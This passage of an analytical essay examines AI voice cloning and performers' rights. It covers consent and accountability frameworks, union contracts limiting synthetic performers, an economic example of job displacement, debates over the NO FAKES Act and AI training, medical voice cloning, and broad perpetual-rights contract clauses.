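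The study by Almeda and colleagues offers some support for this reply. Six of its 15 artists feared harmful misuse of their voices, and six wanted to know how a client would use a recording and to be able to withdraw if the use changed. A well-drafted agreement on consent and control would cover both wishes. Four of the artists used NAVA's list of consent, control and compensation to explain their views.

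Zhou and colleagues built contract-checking software on PRAC3. It reads a contract, scores the risks from 0 to 100 and suggests changes. Tested on an ACX audiobook contract, it flagged a clause that allowed indefinite use of the narrator's voice in AI, and suggested a licence of perhaps one year with a right to opt out. This advice is sensible, but it concerns consent, which is one of the original three terms. In negotiations, therefore, the added terms work mainly as a checklist. An actor who thinks about reputation beforehand is more likely to exclude pornographic and political uses by name.

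Adding reputation is useful when the performer has agreed to the use, because permission for a type of work does not guarantee its quality. The mistranslated podcast is an example, and one of the 20 interviewees feared that audiences would mistake a poor clone for his own acting. A performer could also ask to approve the finished audio, where the product allows it.

Adding privacy is harder to defend. PRAC3 cites the IAPP article in support, but that article calls applying privacy laws to voice actors "misplaced in principle". It argues that a voice is an actor's livelihood as well as personal data, that privacy claims would not bring the payment actors want, and that generative AI does not usually need voiceprints. The last point is reasonable for training a general model but less convincing for zero-shot cloning, because a speaker embedding is close to a voiceprint.

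Almeda and colleagues raise the more practical difficulty that privacy measures designed for the general public may not suit people who publish their voices for work. Performers cannot keep their voices secret and stay in business, but they can ask clients not to extract voiceprints from their recordings. This is the most useful meaning privacy can have for them. Fine's *Emerging AI governance considerations in creative industries* likewise concludes that privacy law only partly covers the copying of voices.

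### Who would have to act

Accountability is the most distinctive of the three additions. Consent covers what a client must do before using a voice, but not what should happen if the client fails to do it. One of the 20 actors had a "No-AI" clause in a video game contract, but the game's makers synthesised the actor's voice because the developers had never seen the clause. Refining the consent requirements further would not have helped this actor, who had already refused.

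PRAC3 defines accountability as a gap but does not say who must fill it. Consent, credit and compensation are easier to apply because each implies that somebody must ask, name or pay the performer. A TikTok user took a voice sample from one interviewed actor's website and made the voice say words the actor had never said. The actor wondered who would be answerable if such clips became more extreme: the actor, the person who made the clone or the TikTok user.

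In practice, performers must do much of the work of finding and reporting misuse of their voices. The *Skyrim* actors learned of the pornographic mods because a member of the modding community compiled a list, which Stewart used to request their removal. Nexus Mods, which hosted the mods, said it might remove such content after a credible complaint from an affected creator or rights holder. ElevenLabs' terms reportedly required users to get consent before cloning a voice. Modders, the software company and the hosting site could each have prevented the harm, but PC Gamer described a system in which actors would have to search the site themselves.

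In the V.O.I.C.E paper, Sharma and colleagues propose some duties for companies and regulators. Companies selling voice generation would pay a fixed share of their voice revenue, or a fee that rises with risk, into a fund for tracing synthetic audio and responding quickly to complaints. Those that offer realistic cloning might also set aside money that they get back only if they pass audits of their complaint handling and watermarks. Regulators would set stricter requirements where the risk is greater, taking into account how much of a person's audio is public and how widely a fake could spread. They reason that providers can prevent and repair harm more easily than the people whose voices they copy.

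This is a better starting point than expecting each actor to monitor the internet, and it would have given the *Skyrim* actors somewhere to go for help. Sharma and colleagues do not say how large the companies' share should be or who would run the fund. The plan also depends on knowing which company's system produced a recording, and in most of the incidents they collected, the technology was unknown.

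## The case for collective limits on replacing performers

Tracing and complaint funds deal with people who break the rules, but performers can also lose work when everyone follows the rules. A client who wants cheap narration needs only one willing actor. Once the client has that actor's consent to a clone and has credited and paid them, it can stop hiring the others. Some researchers and unions therefore want limits that performers set together.

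### Two claims about credit and payment

Sharma and colleagues make this point briefly in the PRAC3 paper. They write that credit "does not prevent economic displacement" and that a one-time payment "might not be adequate if the AI model continues to derive value" from the work indefinitely. Both claims come from their literature review, not their interviews with voice actors, and each rests on a single source.

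They cite Kyi and colleagues for the claim about credit, but that study did not test whether credit protects anyone's work. Its most relevant section covers changes that AI governance may not be able to address. A freelance writer says there that customers order "way less" since AI arrived, and others expect to adapt by getting better at writing prompts. This supports the broader idea that performers could lose work even if companies met all three conditions, but it is not evidence about credit in particular.

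For the claim about payment, they cite Yuri Nagano's *California Creatives Rally Behind State AI Rules to Save Their Artwork* (2025), a report for the San Francisco Public Press. Nagano interviewed visual artists and described serious losses. Reid Southen, who worked on *The Hunger Games*, said his income fell by almost half in 2023. Andrew Leung expected eight weeks of work on one project and got about half that, because the art director had decided to use AI. But the artists complained that companies had taken their work without paying at all, and Nagano does not discuss one-time fees.

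Sharma and colleagues' interviews support the second claim better than the source they cite does. One actor, who wished they had had a lawyer five years earlier, described how their voice was later "rented out" for adverts and games around the world without compensation. Still, both claims are arguments rather than research findings, and the first is easiest to follow with numbers.

### An example with a hundred actors

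Suppose a hundred actors share 1,000 jobs a year that pay $400 each, so each actor does ten jobs and earns $4,000. One of them licenses a clone to a company for $20,000. The company explains exactly what it will do, credits the actor on every recording and pays on time. The clone then takes 300 of the jobs, spread evenly across the group.

Each of the 100 actors loses three jobs, worth $1,200 in total. The actor who licensed the clone is still $18,800 better off in the first year, while the other 99 lose $118,800 between them. The company didn't need their consent and owed them no credit or compensation, because it never used their voices.

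The actor who decides whether to license bears only a hundredth of the loss. In the first year, any fee between $1,200 and $120,000 leaves that actor better off and the group as a whole worse off. If the fee is a single payment, the licensor stays ahead for more than sixteen years, while the others lose another $118,800 every year.

Refusing does not help much either. If two actors would suit the company equally well, each knows that the other may accept, and then the three jobs disappear anyway. Competition between the two can also push the fee far below $20,000.

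Some actors have always undercut others by working for less, but an actor can only be in one studio at a time, while a clone can do 300 jobs as easily as three.

The example assumes that clients would accept the clone in place of any of the hundred actors, and that the number of jobs stays the same. If clients used the clone only for jobs they would have given that actor, it could replace at most ten jobs a year, worth $4,000, and the fee would cover five years of that income. The argument is therefore stronger for work such as e-learning or telephone menus, where many voices will do, than for a famous cartoon character. The argument also doesn't show how much work performers have already lost to AI, which has to be measured.

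Generic synthetic voices make individual refusal even less effective. If sixty of the actors agreed to let a developer train a model on their recordings, the forty who refused would still lose work to its voices.

### Data that affects other people

An externality is a cost that a deal imposes on outsiders. *Too Much Data* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2022) studies one that arises when people sell personal data that also reveals something about others. VoxEU's plain-language account of the research, *Can we have too much data*, gives the example of Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The firm used data from about 270,000 Facebook users who installed an app to infer detailed information about more than 50 million people.

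The model starts with a platform and two users whose data is so similar that either set reveals almost everything about both people. The platform values a unit of information about a user at 1, while the first user values the same unit of privacy at ½, so she sells. The platform now knows nearly everything about the second user, who has little privacy left to protect and will sell for almost nothing. The second user's data also reveals the first user, so her price falls to almost nothing too. The platform gets both sets of data for roughly zero, however much the second user cares about privacy.

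Acemoglu and colleagues measure the combined gain to the platform and the users as

Social surplus = ∑ᵢ (1 − vᵢ) Iᵢ

where Iᵢ is the amount of information the platform gains about user i, and vᵢ is the value that user places on keeping it private. If the platform learns one unit about each user and the second user's value is 3, the total is (1 − ½) + (1 − 3) = −1.5. Without any sale it would have been zero, so everyone together would do better if the market did not exist. If the second user's value is 1 or less, the sale is efficient, although the platform keeps nearly all of the benefit.

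The hundred actors face a similar problem with prices. Other people's decisions expose them anyway, so the fee an actor will accept to license a clone is a poor measure of what the work is worth to them. More buyers might not help, because in the model competition between platforms does not solve the problem and can make it worse.

Acemoglu and colleagues, however, model a different harm, the loss of privacy, which the platform's gain may not outweigh. Most of the money the actors lose is saved by someone else. Leaving aside the cost of running the clone, the company pays $20,000 in the first year for work that used to cost $120,000, and it or its customers keep the other $100,000. Economists do not usually call it a market failure when a cheaper supplier takes business from a more expensive one. The model helps to explain why individual deals cannot protect the profession, but anyone who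 wants to protect it needs a further reason, such as fairness to the people whose recordings made the technology possible.

The proposed remedies also do not fit voice cloning well. Acemoglu and colleagues find that a separate tax on each person's data sales could solve the problem but would be impractical. They propose an intermediary that removes from each user's data whatever it reveals about other people. That would defeat the purpose of a speech dataset, since developers train general models to learn what speakers have in common.

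Viljoen (2021) makes a legal argument that comes closer to the actors' complaint. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, she argues that data in a digital economy is collected to relate people to one another as members of populations. In a shorter piece, *Socializing Data Value* (2021), she criticises both reformers who want to give individuals control over their data and those who want to get them paid for it, because she thinks both overlook these relations. LPE Project's *Data Governance for a Society of Equals* gives the example of a person who lets Google collect her data, "even for a wage". Google can then use it to profile and act on other people who share her characteristics.

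Control and payment are close to consent and compensation, so Viljoen's criticism applies to two of the three Cs. Her alternative is democratic governance of data. For voices, this would presumably give the other 99 actors a say in the licence, but it might also give a say to authors who cannot afford a narrator and blind readers who want more audiobooks. A vote among performers alone would be narrower and closer to ordinary trade unionism.

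### Limits that performers could set together

The most direct remedy is to replace individual consent with collective consent. Kyi and colleagues suggest that lawmakers consider representative bodies such as works councils, which employees elect in some European countries. SAG-AFTRA has secured a form of collective consent for advertising. According to its *2025 Commercials Contracts* page, companies cannot use performers' data to train AI without the union's consent.

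If the hundred actors voted on the clone, they would have good reason to reject the $20,000 offer and hold out for at least $120,000 a year, shared among them. They would also be better able to understand what they were agreeing to. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech and Its Implications* (2026) points out that workers rarely have the expertise or bargaining power to challenge a complex system alone. It cites Spain's Riders Law, which requires companies to inform workers' representatives about algorithms that affect working conditions.

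Collective consent fails, though, if the company can find a 101st actor who did not take part in the vote. Since a clone needs only one willing person, no group of performers is likely to control the whole supply of voices. The other proposals avoid this problem by restricting the client's use of synthetic performers instead of the developer's access to recordings.

One such restriction is a duty to bargain before replacing a performer. SAG-AFTRA negotiated this for film and television in 2026 with the AMPTP, which represents the studios. It covers "synthetics", generated performers that are not copies of any identifiable person. According to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA's New AI Protections*, a producer who wants to give a human role to a synthetic must notify the union, bargain with it, and show that the synthetic brings "significant additional value" compared with both a performer in person and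 a digital replica of a union performer. If the two sides disagree, the union can go to arbitration and seek more than a human would have earned.

The contract does not define "significant additional value". Crabtree-Ireland, the union's chief negotiator, thinks the uncertainty itself deters producers, because one who guesses wrong may have to pay damages. He also expects the process to take about a month, which is inconvenient for producers who have already booked a studio. Both deterrents depend on the union being able to afford to bring cases.

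SAG-AFTRA at first wanted to remove the financial incentive to replace performers. Swezey (2026), in *Actors union is bargaining for 'Tilly tax' on AI film characters*, describes a proposed fee that would make a synthetic performer cost as much as a human one. The "Tilly tax" is named after Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated actress. Crabtree-Ireland argued that hiring humans has to make economic sense for producers. If a generic voice took 300 jobs from the hundred actors, the client would owe $120,000 and save nothing.

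The studios refused, and two studio sources told TheWrap that they did not want to set terms for a use that was still hypothetical. Advertisers had already accepted something similar. Marcus, Isselin and Faro (2025), lawyers for the advertising industry's negotiators, describe the terms in *2025 SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contracts MOAs Transform in the Digital Age*. When a synthetic performer appears alongside at least one human on camera, the producer pays one and a half session fees, plus the use fees a human would have earned and contributions to the union's benefit plans. If every performer is synthetic, the contracts fix no payment, and the parties only have to negotiate in good faith over what contribution, if any, the producer owes.

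ILN IP Insider's *New SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract Is Now in Effect* (2025) reports that advertisers may generally use synthetic performers as long as saving money is not the main reason. It says the fees for using them go to the union's pension and health funds, so an actor who misses out on a job gets no direct payment for it. If a fee succeeds in keeping humans employed, few producers will pay it, so it will raise little money for the performers who are still replaced.

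A firmer limit would reserve certain roles for humans. None of these agreements does this, and TheWrap considers an outright ban impossible for any union to negotiate. The 2026 film and television deal comes closest, but it offers a statement of intention, which is much weaker than a reserved role. According to Screen Global Production's *SAG-AFTRA reveals details of new four-year deal with producers* (2026), the studios agreed to a principle "strongly favoring human performances" and stated that they "do not intend" to put synthetics in human roles without significant additional value.

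If performers wanted to reserve some work, junior jobs would be the obvious place to start. Sharma and colleagues worry that cheap synthetic speech will displace entry-level audiobook narration. Nicole Hendrix, co-founder of the Concept Art Association, told Nagano that AI was already eliminating many entry-level roles in her field and that the next generation would have fewer masters as a result. Neither proposes a quota, but clients who save money by replacing beginners don't bear the cost of a later shortage of experienced performers. That is a better economic reason for a limit than lost income alone.

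### Objections to collective limits

Critics can reply that collective limits protect established performers. An actor who rarely gets past the audition might prefer to license a clone, and would reasonably resent a rule made by people who already have plenty of work. But newcomers depend most on the junior jobs that companies are likely to automate first, so it is not obvious whether the limits would help or hurt them.

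Who can legally set the limits matters more. Kyi and colleagues note that most freelancers cannot bargain collectively under labour law, because doing so would breach competition law. If the hundred actors were freelancers and agreed never to license a clone for less than $120,000, a regulator could treat them as a cartel. A union can negotiate for the jobs its contracts cover, but much voice work is non-union.

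Limits also raise costs. A client who must pay human rates for synthetic speech may charge listeners more or cancel the project. Kyi and colleagues consider the wider objection that regulation could slow the adoption of generative AI and harm economic growth. They reply that its net benefit is extremely hard to estimate. They also cite the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who attributes Europe's weaker technology industry more to fragmented markets, scarce funding and risk aversion than to regulation.

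A better answer is to apply the limits only to jobs that a human would otherwise have done. An author who could never have afforded a narrator could then use a synthetic voice freely, without taking work from an actor. The 2026 film deal contains a test of this kind, but such a test would be hard to enforce for small voice jobs. Every client has a reason to claim that they would not have hired anyone, and an actor who never heard about the job would struggle to prove otherwise.

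A harder objection to answer is that collective limits also bind performers who want to license their voices. In the example, a vote against the clone costs one actor $18,800 in the first year. A collective vote may also involve only a minority of the people it binds. SAG-AFTRA's magazine article *More AI Protections. Enhanced Scale Compensation. A Path to One Pension* (2026) reports that 91.42% of returned ballots favoured the film and television deal. But Dalton (2026), in *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*, puts turnout at about 19%, so roughly 17% of eligible members voted for terms that apply to everyone.

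Unions already restrict their members in this way by setting minimum rates, which stop an actor from taking a job for less. The same approach could work for clones. Each performer would decide whether to license their voice, and the union would set a minimum price for each use. The 2025 advertising contract does roughly this. Marcus and colleagues report that a producer needs the performer's own consent for a digital replica and must pay one and a half session fees for each commercial in which the replica does work the performer would have done in person. At that rate, the clone in the example would cost $600 a job, so the client would save money by hiring one of the other 99 actors for $400.

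## The case for freer use of voices and recordings

A minimum price for each use of a clone would make synthetic speech more expensive. AI developers, civil liberties groups and some researchers object even to a much milder rule that would only require companies to get each performer's permission. Some are concerned about its effect on AI training, others about parody and political comment, and others about the people who benefit from cheap synthetic speech.

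### Learning from a crowd

Developers argue that training a model takes nothing that belongs to any one contributor. OpenAI's *Comment Regarding Request for Comments on Intellectual Property Protection for Artificial Intelligence*, a response to a 2019 inquiry by the US Patent and Trademark Office, maintains that training is fair use, the American rule that permits some unlicensed uses of copyrighted material. Anthropic later made a similar argument about its Claude model to the US Copyright Office. The Copyright Alliance (2023), which represents rights holders, quotes the company as calling training a "transformative use", meaning one with a new purpose. In its own submission, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z, 2023) asked that responsibly designed AI remain "both lawful to create and open to use".

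For speech, the argument is that a model learns general patterns of pronunciation and intonation, which no narrator owns. A ten-hour audiobook would make up two millionths of the 5 million hours of speech used to train Qwen3-TTS, so leaving it out would probably make no audible difference. People also learn to narrate by listening to other narrators, without paying them for it.

Performers can accept most of this and still object. Each contribution is tiny, but there would be no model without them. An actor can also lose work to a generic voice that doesn't resemble theirs, as could happen in the example of the hundred actors. The Copyright Alliance (2025) makes the same complaint about generative AI more broadly, which it says produces material that "acts as a substitute for the ingested works". Training and copying are less separate than developers suggest, because the model trained on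 many people's voices is what allows a user to clone one person's voice from three seconds of audio.

Training a model on many people's voices is different from selling a copy of one person's voice, and it calls for a different remedy. A right of veto protects actors from being cloned, but it does very little for an actor whose recordings make up two millionths of a dataset, because the developer can leave them out and sell the same product. Paying contributors as a group would address their lost work more directly.

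### Who can afford to ask

Requiring permission from every speaker would be expensive. A single podcast episode may have several guests, and the person who uploaded it can't consent for them. At Ethovox's rate of $148 for each additional half-hour of recording, 5 million hours would cost about $1.5 billion, and even the 1,000 hours in LibriSpeech would cost about $296,000. Licences for existing recordings should be much cheaper, but a large company could still afford them more easily than a university laboratory could.

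Languages with few speakers would be the worst off if developers had to negotiate with every contributor, because developers would start with the languages that bring in the most customers. Qwen3-TTS covers only ten languages despite its enormous dataset.

In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government proposed a cheaper rule, under which developers could train on copyright works unless the owner had opted out. The opt-out would do little for voice actors, because the client often owns the copyright in their recordings and would make that decision. According to the law firm CMS, the government is also considering a new right for people over their digital likeness. A country could therefore loosen its rules on training while tightening those on cloning.

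Performers can point out that researchers already ask for consent. The Speech Accessibility Project (2024), based at the University of Illinois, recruits people with ALS, the most common form of motor neurone disease, to improve speech recognition for people like them. If researchers can get consent from people who find it hard to speak, a company can get it from professional narrators. Mozilla's Common Voice project has also collected sentences from volunteers in more than a hundred languages.

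But the Illinois project had funding from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft, so it is better evidence that asking for consent is possible than that small organisations can afford it. Volunteers reading single sentences into a laptop also don't sound like audiobook narrators, so a developer who wants polished, expressive speech has good reason to prefer professional recordings. That is a good argument for paying the professionals who make them.

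The cost of getting permission is therefore a reason to exempt non-commercial research and work on languages with few speakers, but a poor reason to exempt a company that sells an English voice generator to advertisers.

### Parody, commentary and impressions

The free speech objections mostly concern the NO FAKES Act, an American bill that would give everyone the right to authorise digital replicas of their voice or face. Congress has seen four versions in about three years. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the latest in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). Senator Ted Cruz blocked it on the Senate floor on September 30, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026).

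The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, starts from the principle that people may often depict others without asking. EFF noted in *NO FAKES Act* (2024), a briefing on an earlier version of the bill, that news, commentary and art "do not require payment or even permission". A comedian can imitate a president without anyone's consent, and would lose much of their material if consent were required.

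During the 2024 campaign, Donald Trump posted an AI-generated video that appeared to show Kamala Harris addressing an arena in front of a hammer and sickle. The Center for Democracy & Technology and eight other groups used this example to warn the Senate committee that Harris, or someone acting for her, could demand the video's removal (CDT, 2025). They call this a "heckler's veto", because a website that risks a penalty for leaving a video up, and none for taking it down, will usually take it down. EFF puts the maximum penalty in the 2026 bill at $750,000 per work.

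The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), as amended in committee, answers some of these objections. It covers only a "computer-generated" and "highly realistic" representation that is "readily identifiable" as a particular person. It therefore does not cover human impressionists, and EFF exaggerates when it says the bill creates a property right in someone's "general style". The bill also excludes news, documentaries, commentary, criticism, satire and parody, unless the replica depicts sexually explicit conduct, so the pornographic game modifications would not be exempt even if their makers called them parody.

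*The NO FAKES Act is a real threat to free expression*, published by the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), gives another example, in which a teacher generates a video of Ronald Reagan explaining his Cold War strategy and then faces thousands of dollars in damages. Under the 2026 text, this teacher would probably be safe if they worked at an accredited non-profit school, because the bill excludes such schools and their employees when they aren't seeking commercial advantage. A history enthusiast who posted the same video online would have to rely on the exclusion for historical works, which doesn't apply if viewers get the false impression that the recording is genuine.

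The wording of the parody exclusion is a more serious problem, because it protects only "bona fide" parody and commentary that is "consistent with the public interest". The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the First Amendment contains neither condition. It cites Senator Peter Welch, who argued in committee that the bill was needed to stop an AI-generated advert attacking a Vermont congresswoman, because the advert "was not satire". Welch is one of the bill's sponsors, so critics have reason to worry that it would be used against political attacks. Reason reported an earlier objection by Katherine Klosek of the Association of Research Libraries that a fixed list of exceptions lacks the flexibility of fair use.

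Most of these groups would prefer a narrower law, and a ban on deceptive replicas seems the obvious choice. It would cover a fake endorsement but not an obvious joke. It would also fail to protect a narrator whose cloned voice reads an audiobook with a clear label on the cover, because the narrator loses the job even though nobody is deceived. Performers need a right over commercial uses of their voices as well as protection from impersonation, and a law could provide both without covering unpaid political parody.

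Clones also threaten impressionists more than the bill does. James Earl Jones, the original voice of Darth Vader, agreed to let a company recreate the character from his old recordings. After his death, and with his family's approval, the game *Fortnite* added a Vader that could talk to players in Jones's cloned voice. In May 2025, SAG-AFTRA filed a complaint against a subsidiary of the game's maker for failing to bargain over the use. The union supported performers' right to license replicas, but it was also defending actors who had imitated Jones's Vader in earlier games.

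In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Outlines Serious Concerns with the NO FAKES Act* (2024), libraries, technology companies and civil liberties groups warned that competition from a lucrative market in dead celebrities would threaten living performers. The 2026 bill would let heirs keep the right for up to 70 years after a death if they continue to use it.

### What patients and listeners gain

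People who have lost their own voices have the most sympathetic claim to the technology. ElevenLabs gives them free voice clones through a programme that started with ALS patients and now includes people with oral cancers, Parkinson's disease and other conditions. ElevenLabs' *Impact Program* reports a total of more than 7,000 clones, and the company's *Expanding access* gives a target of one million.

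In October 2026, the company extended the offer to patients across Spain through adELA, the Spanish ALS association. Europa Press' *ElevenLabs y adELA se unen para que el paciente de ELA* (2026) describes the process. A patient registers on the company's website and sends adELA proof of a voice disorder. The system then builds the clone from new or old recordings, and a speech therapist installs it. Patients who cannot use their hands type by looking at letters on a screen while a camera follows their eyes.

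Juanan, one of the patients who demonstrated the system, decided to clone his voice because he knew from his diagnosis that it would fade. Another, Antonio, can no longer speak. He said his family and friends were delighted to hear him again, but he could not keep up with a conversation and had to choose when to speak. Bridging Voice's *Giving Tuesday* (2026) also stresses that a clone helps only if someone sets it up and teaches the family to use it. The charity has supported more than 8,000 people with ALS, though some of them may not have clones.

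Price matters to these patients. The *Voice banking services comparison chart* (2025) from the MND Association, a British charity, lists a rival service, Acapela, at about £90 a year or £895 outright, although the charity can cover the cost.

These patients are asking for copies of their own voices, so the conflict over consent is about training, where models learn from other speakers. *AI helps UK woman rediscover lost voice after 25 years* (Rowe, 2025) describes how the voice of Sarah Ezekiel, an artist, was rebuilt from eight barely audible seconds of an old home video. Eight seconds contain only a fraction of the sounds and intonations she would need, and a model can supply the rest only because it has learned from other people's speech. In a brain implant study described in *A Lost Voice Regained*, researchers similarly adjusted an already trained speech model with a patient's old recordings,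 including podcasts. He could then "speak" about 32 words a minute in a voice similar to his former one.

Performers can reply that a company could build the same service on licensed recordings. Most of the technology's customers aren't patients, and a free programme for several thousand people does not justify paying nothing for the recordings behind a company's commercial products. Lawmakers can exempt medical uses if they want to protect them.

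Listeners each gain less, but many more people benefit. Suppose a narrator charges $200 per finished hour, so a ten-hour book costs $2,000. An author who earns $5 a copy must sell 400 audiobooks to recover that, which many self-published authors never will. A synthetic voice would let blind readers and commuters hear the book, and no narrator would lose a job. But a publisher who could easily afford a narrator can use the same voice and has the same reason to choose it.

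In dubbing, the person who consents may not be the one who loses work. An American actor may be delighted to "speak" Spanish in their own voice, and Spanish viewers may prefer it, but the performer who would have dubbed the role in Madrid has no say.

### Performers who license willingly

Some performers want to sell clones of their voices, for various reasons. Narrators on ACX can use a replica to earn income from books they have no time to record. Cissy Jones, the founder of Ethovox, wanted performers to have a say in the technology. James Earl Jones was in his nineties when a recreation of his Darth Vader voice reached television, and licensing it let the character continue without him having to perform. Val Kilmer, who lost much of his voice after treatment for throat cancer, worked with the British company Sonantic on a clone made from old recordings.

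Performers like these are better evidence for consent than for freer use, because each of them agreed to a particular arrangement, though developers sometimes treat them as evidence that the profession can live with AI. These performers do have a legitimate complaint about strict rules. The NO FAKES Act would limit a living person's licence to ten years and require a signed agreement with a reasonably specific description of the intended uses. An ageing actor could not sell a permanent licence for a higher price unless a union contract governed the deal.

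EFF and its allies worry that performers will sign away too much. Their 2026 letter describes a background actor who signs a release on set and finds that someone else controls their face and voice for years. This is a real danger for people with little bargaining power, and the bill's ten-year limit only partly removes it. Although EFF and its allies oppose the bill, their concern is an argument for stricter consent.

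### Concessions

The two sides are closer on cloning than their campaigns suggest. *Blackburn, Coons, Salazar, Dean, Colleagues Introduce Revised Version of NO FAKES Act* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, lists OpenAI, YouTube, TikTok and IBM as endorsers of the 2026 bill. Spotify, which still wants changes to the bill, said artists "should control if and how their voices are used". Even EFF's *NO FAKES Act* (2025) accepts that deceptive replicas "can cause real harms" and that Congress may consider targeted fixes.

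Performers' groups have made concessions as well. SAG-AFTRA and NAVA support a bill that exempts parody and commentary, and its sponsors added a procedure for challenging wrongful removals. The bill also protects companies that sell general cloning software, as long as they don't design or market it mainly for copying particular people without permission. It regulates what people publish and which tools they sell, so it wouldn't stop a developer from training on a narrator's audiobooks without asking.

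That leaves training as the main disagreement. David Israelite, head of the National Music Publishers' Association, endorsed the bill but said that more was needed, "including protections against unlicensed training". OpenAI also endorsed it, after asking the Trump administration to preserve AI models' "ability to learn from copyrighted material", according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI calls for US government to codify 'fair use' for AI training*.

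## Whether one consent can cover later AI training

A client can avoid much of the dispute over training by getting the performer to sign a clause that covers AI. But the performer may have signed it years before anyone built the system that the client now wants to use.

### A clause for every future technology

One of the 20 voice actors whom Sharma and colleagues interviewed was the original male voice of a large technology company's digital assistant. The company paid the actor for one recording session and then paid a yearly fee for the actor not to work for its competitors. In return, the actor granted rights "in any form or technology now known or unknown, in perpetuity". Some time after the assistant's release, the actor learned from a daughter and a friend that the company had rented the voice to other firms. The actor received no extra pay when it appeared in explainer videos, commercials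 and a video game's chat feature, and people kept asking the actor about a hotel advert in Berlin.

The actor has since negotiated higher pay, but says the original deal fixed pay at a much lower rate than that of the performer of the assistant's female voice, who reportedly earns about $250,000 a year. The researchers' table lists the renegotiation as failed, which does not match the actor's account.

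The words "in any form" allow use in any product, so a voice recorded for an assistant can also advertise a hotel. "Technology now known or unknown" allows any method, and "in perpetuity" removes any time limit. The quoted words don't let the company pass its rights to another firm, so the rentals presumably relied on another term, such as a right to sublicense.

Entertainment companies used wording like this long before AI. It lets a studio release an old film on disc or by streaming without finding the whole cast again. The audience sees the original performance in a new format. With a synthetic voice, the same wording can permit performances that the actor never gave.

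In this case, though, the actor must have known that the recordings were for a synthetic voice, but was surprised by who else would use it. Listing the permitted products and companies in the contract would have prevented most of the trouble, even if the wording about unknown technology had stayed. That wording may matter more from now on, because the company could argue that it allows them to train a far better model on the old recordings.

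Kyi and colleagues consider it impossible to consent to unspecified future uses and unknown technologies. This is slightly too strong, since people sell houses without knowing what the buyer will do with them. Unlike a seller who moves out, though, an actor has to keep working with the same voice. A fair price is also hard to set for uses that neither side can describe.

### Hidden and open clauses

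The assistant's voice actor was able to read the clause and regrets not having asked a lawyer to review it. The audiobook narrator in the same study never saw the clause permitting a clone. It was in an exhibit signed by the publisher and was discovered only after the audiobook was in distribution. A lawyer could have helped only if the publisher had handed over the exhibit. A rule requiring the performer's own signature on AI terms would have helped, because the publisher could not then have agreed to them alone.

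Other actors in the study had no clear clause to rely on. Two described clients who assumed from an exchange of emails that they had bought full rights forever, and two had contracts that did not mention AI voices. If a contract does not mention AI, the client may argue that a general grant of rights covers it, and the actor may argue that nobody had AI in mind.

Stating the terms openly does not solve the problem either. On October 23, 2026, Equity, the British performers' union, warned its members about the explicit terms of a video game casting (*Urgent Information on Galaxy Video Game Casting*, 2026). Performers would assign all rights in their image, voice, likeness and performance to the game's publisher, which could use the recordings in any way, anywhere, for ever. They would also accept "AI/LLM Training and Speech Model Usage" and receive a single buyout fee.

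Equity told members that the resulting voice model would probably be recognisable to them and that the publisher could use it instead of paying for further sessions. If the model were used to voice a sequel, the performer would earn nothing more. It could also be used to voice opinions that the performer would have refused to read in a studio.

An assignment goes further than a licence because it transfers the rights to the client. An actor who signed this one might later need the publisher's permission to license a clone elsewhere. The terms also do not let the actor accept the training of a general model but refuse a recognisable copy. An actor who understood all of this before signing would have given informed consent, but would have no further say over the recordings.

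### Agreeing while the technology is weak

Whether people consent also depends on what they think AI can do at the time. Almost all the creative workers Kyi and colleagues interviewed thought generative AI was not yet good enough to replace them. One software engineer was fairly comfortable with training because "I know the tools aren't that powerful right now", but would be much more reluctant if a model could learn enough from his code to threaten his job prospects. A creative writer felt her work belonged to the client once the client had paid for it. She didn't mind training either, but worried about the day AI could write a convincing novel.

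Voice actors have already experienced such a change. A narrator who signed a broad contract in 2018 could reasonably have assumed that a finished audiobook had little use in making a synthetic voice. Within five years, zero-shot cloning had made the same recordings much more valuable to the client, although the contract had not changed.

This timing favours whoever collects the recordings. Performers ask for less while the technology seems harmless, and the files do not wear out, so a developer can gather them cheaply and use them when better models arrive. The developer is also likely to know more than a narrator about what those models will be able to do. Some people become more willing over time, like the Spanish patient who cloned his voice because he knew he would lose it. But they can agree later, whereas someone who has granted perpetual rights can't easily take them back.

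### Consent from people who need the job

Several employees told Kyi and colleagues that they could not really refuse. A software engineer said of his employer that "they could do whatever they want with our code". The researchers conclude that when work is scarce and pay is falling, workers may be free to refuse only in theory, because the alternative is unemployment.

Most voice actors are freelancers, so no single employer has this power over them, but a client can still make an AI clause a condition of the job. An agent who later represented the assistant's voice actor asked a television client to confirm that it would not use a recording for AI. The client would not confirm anything, so they turned the job down. An actor with an agent and a steady income can afford to turn down work. Sharma and colleagues describe actors with little experience and few resources as more likely to accept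 unclear terms.

Even well-known performers can lose roles by refusing to let companies train AI on their voices. Walker (2026), in *Hasbro Tries To Force Child Actors Into Signing AI Voice Contracts*, mentions that Mega Man's voice actor left the series' twelfth game after its publisher, Capcom, rejected a union contract that barred such training.

Performers have the least power before a client hires them, since the client can choose someone else. Once a series or game is under way, replacing a familiar voice is expensive. The current SAG-AFTRA agreement for video games addresses this by generally preventing employers from obtaining consent for future games at the time of hiring, according to *Inside the New SAG-AFTRA Interactive Media Agreement*, a guide by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit.

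### The Peppa Pig dispute

Unequal power is a greater problem when the performer is a child. The Agents of Young Performers Association, a British group, published its *Open Letter to Studios and Producers* on June 22, 2026. The agents wrote that a major studio behind a long-running animated series had offered child voice actors contracts with a compulsory AI clause. They said the clause allowed the studio to use a child's voice in "all commercial assets" of the franchise, and that the studio refused to remove it. Foley's *Peppa Pig faces its biggest controversy since its infamous banned episode* (2026) reports the association's complaint that companies often present such clauses as compulsory and that children can lose work if they refuse.

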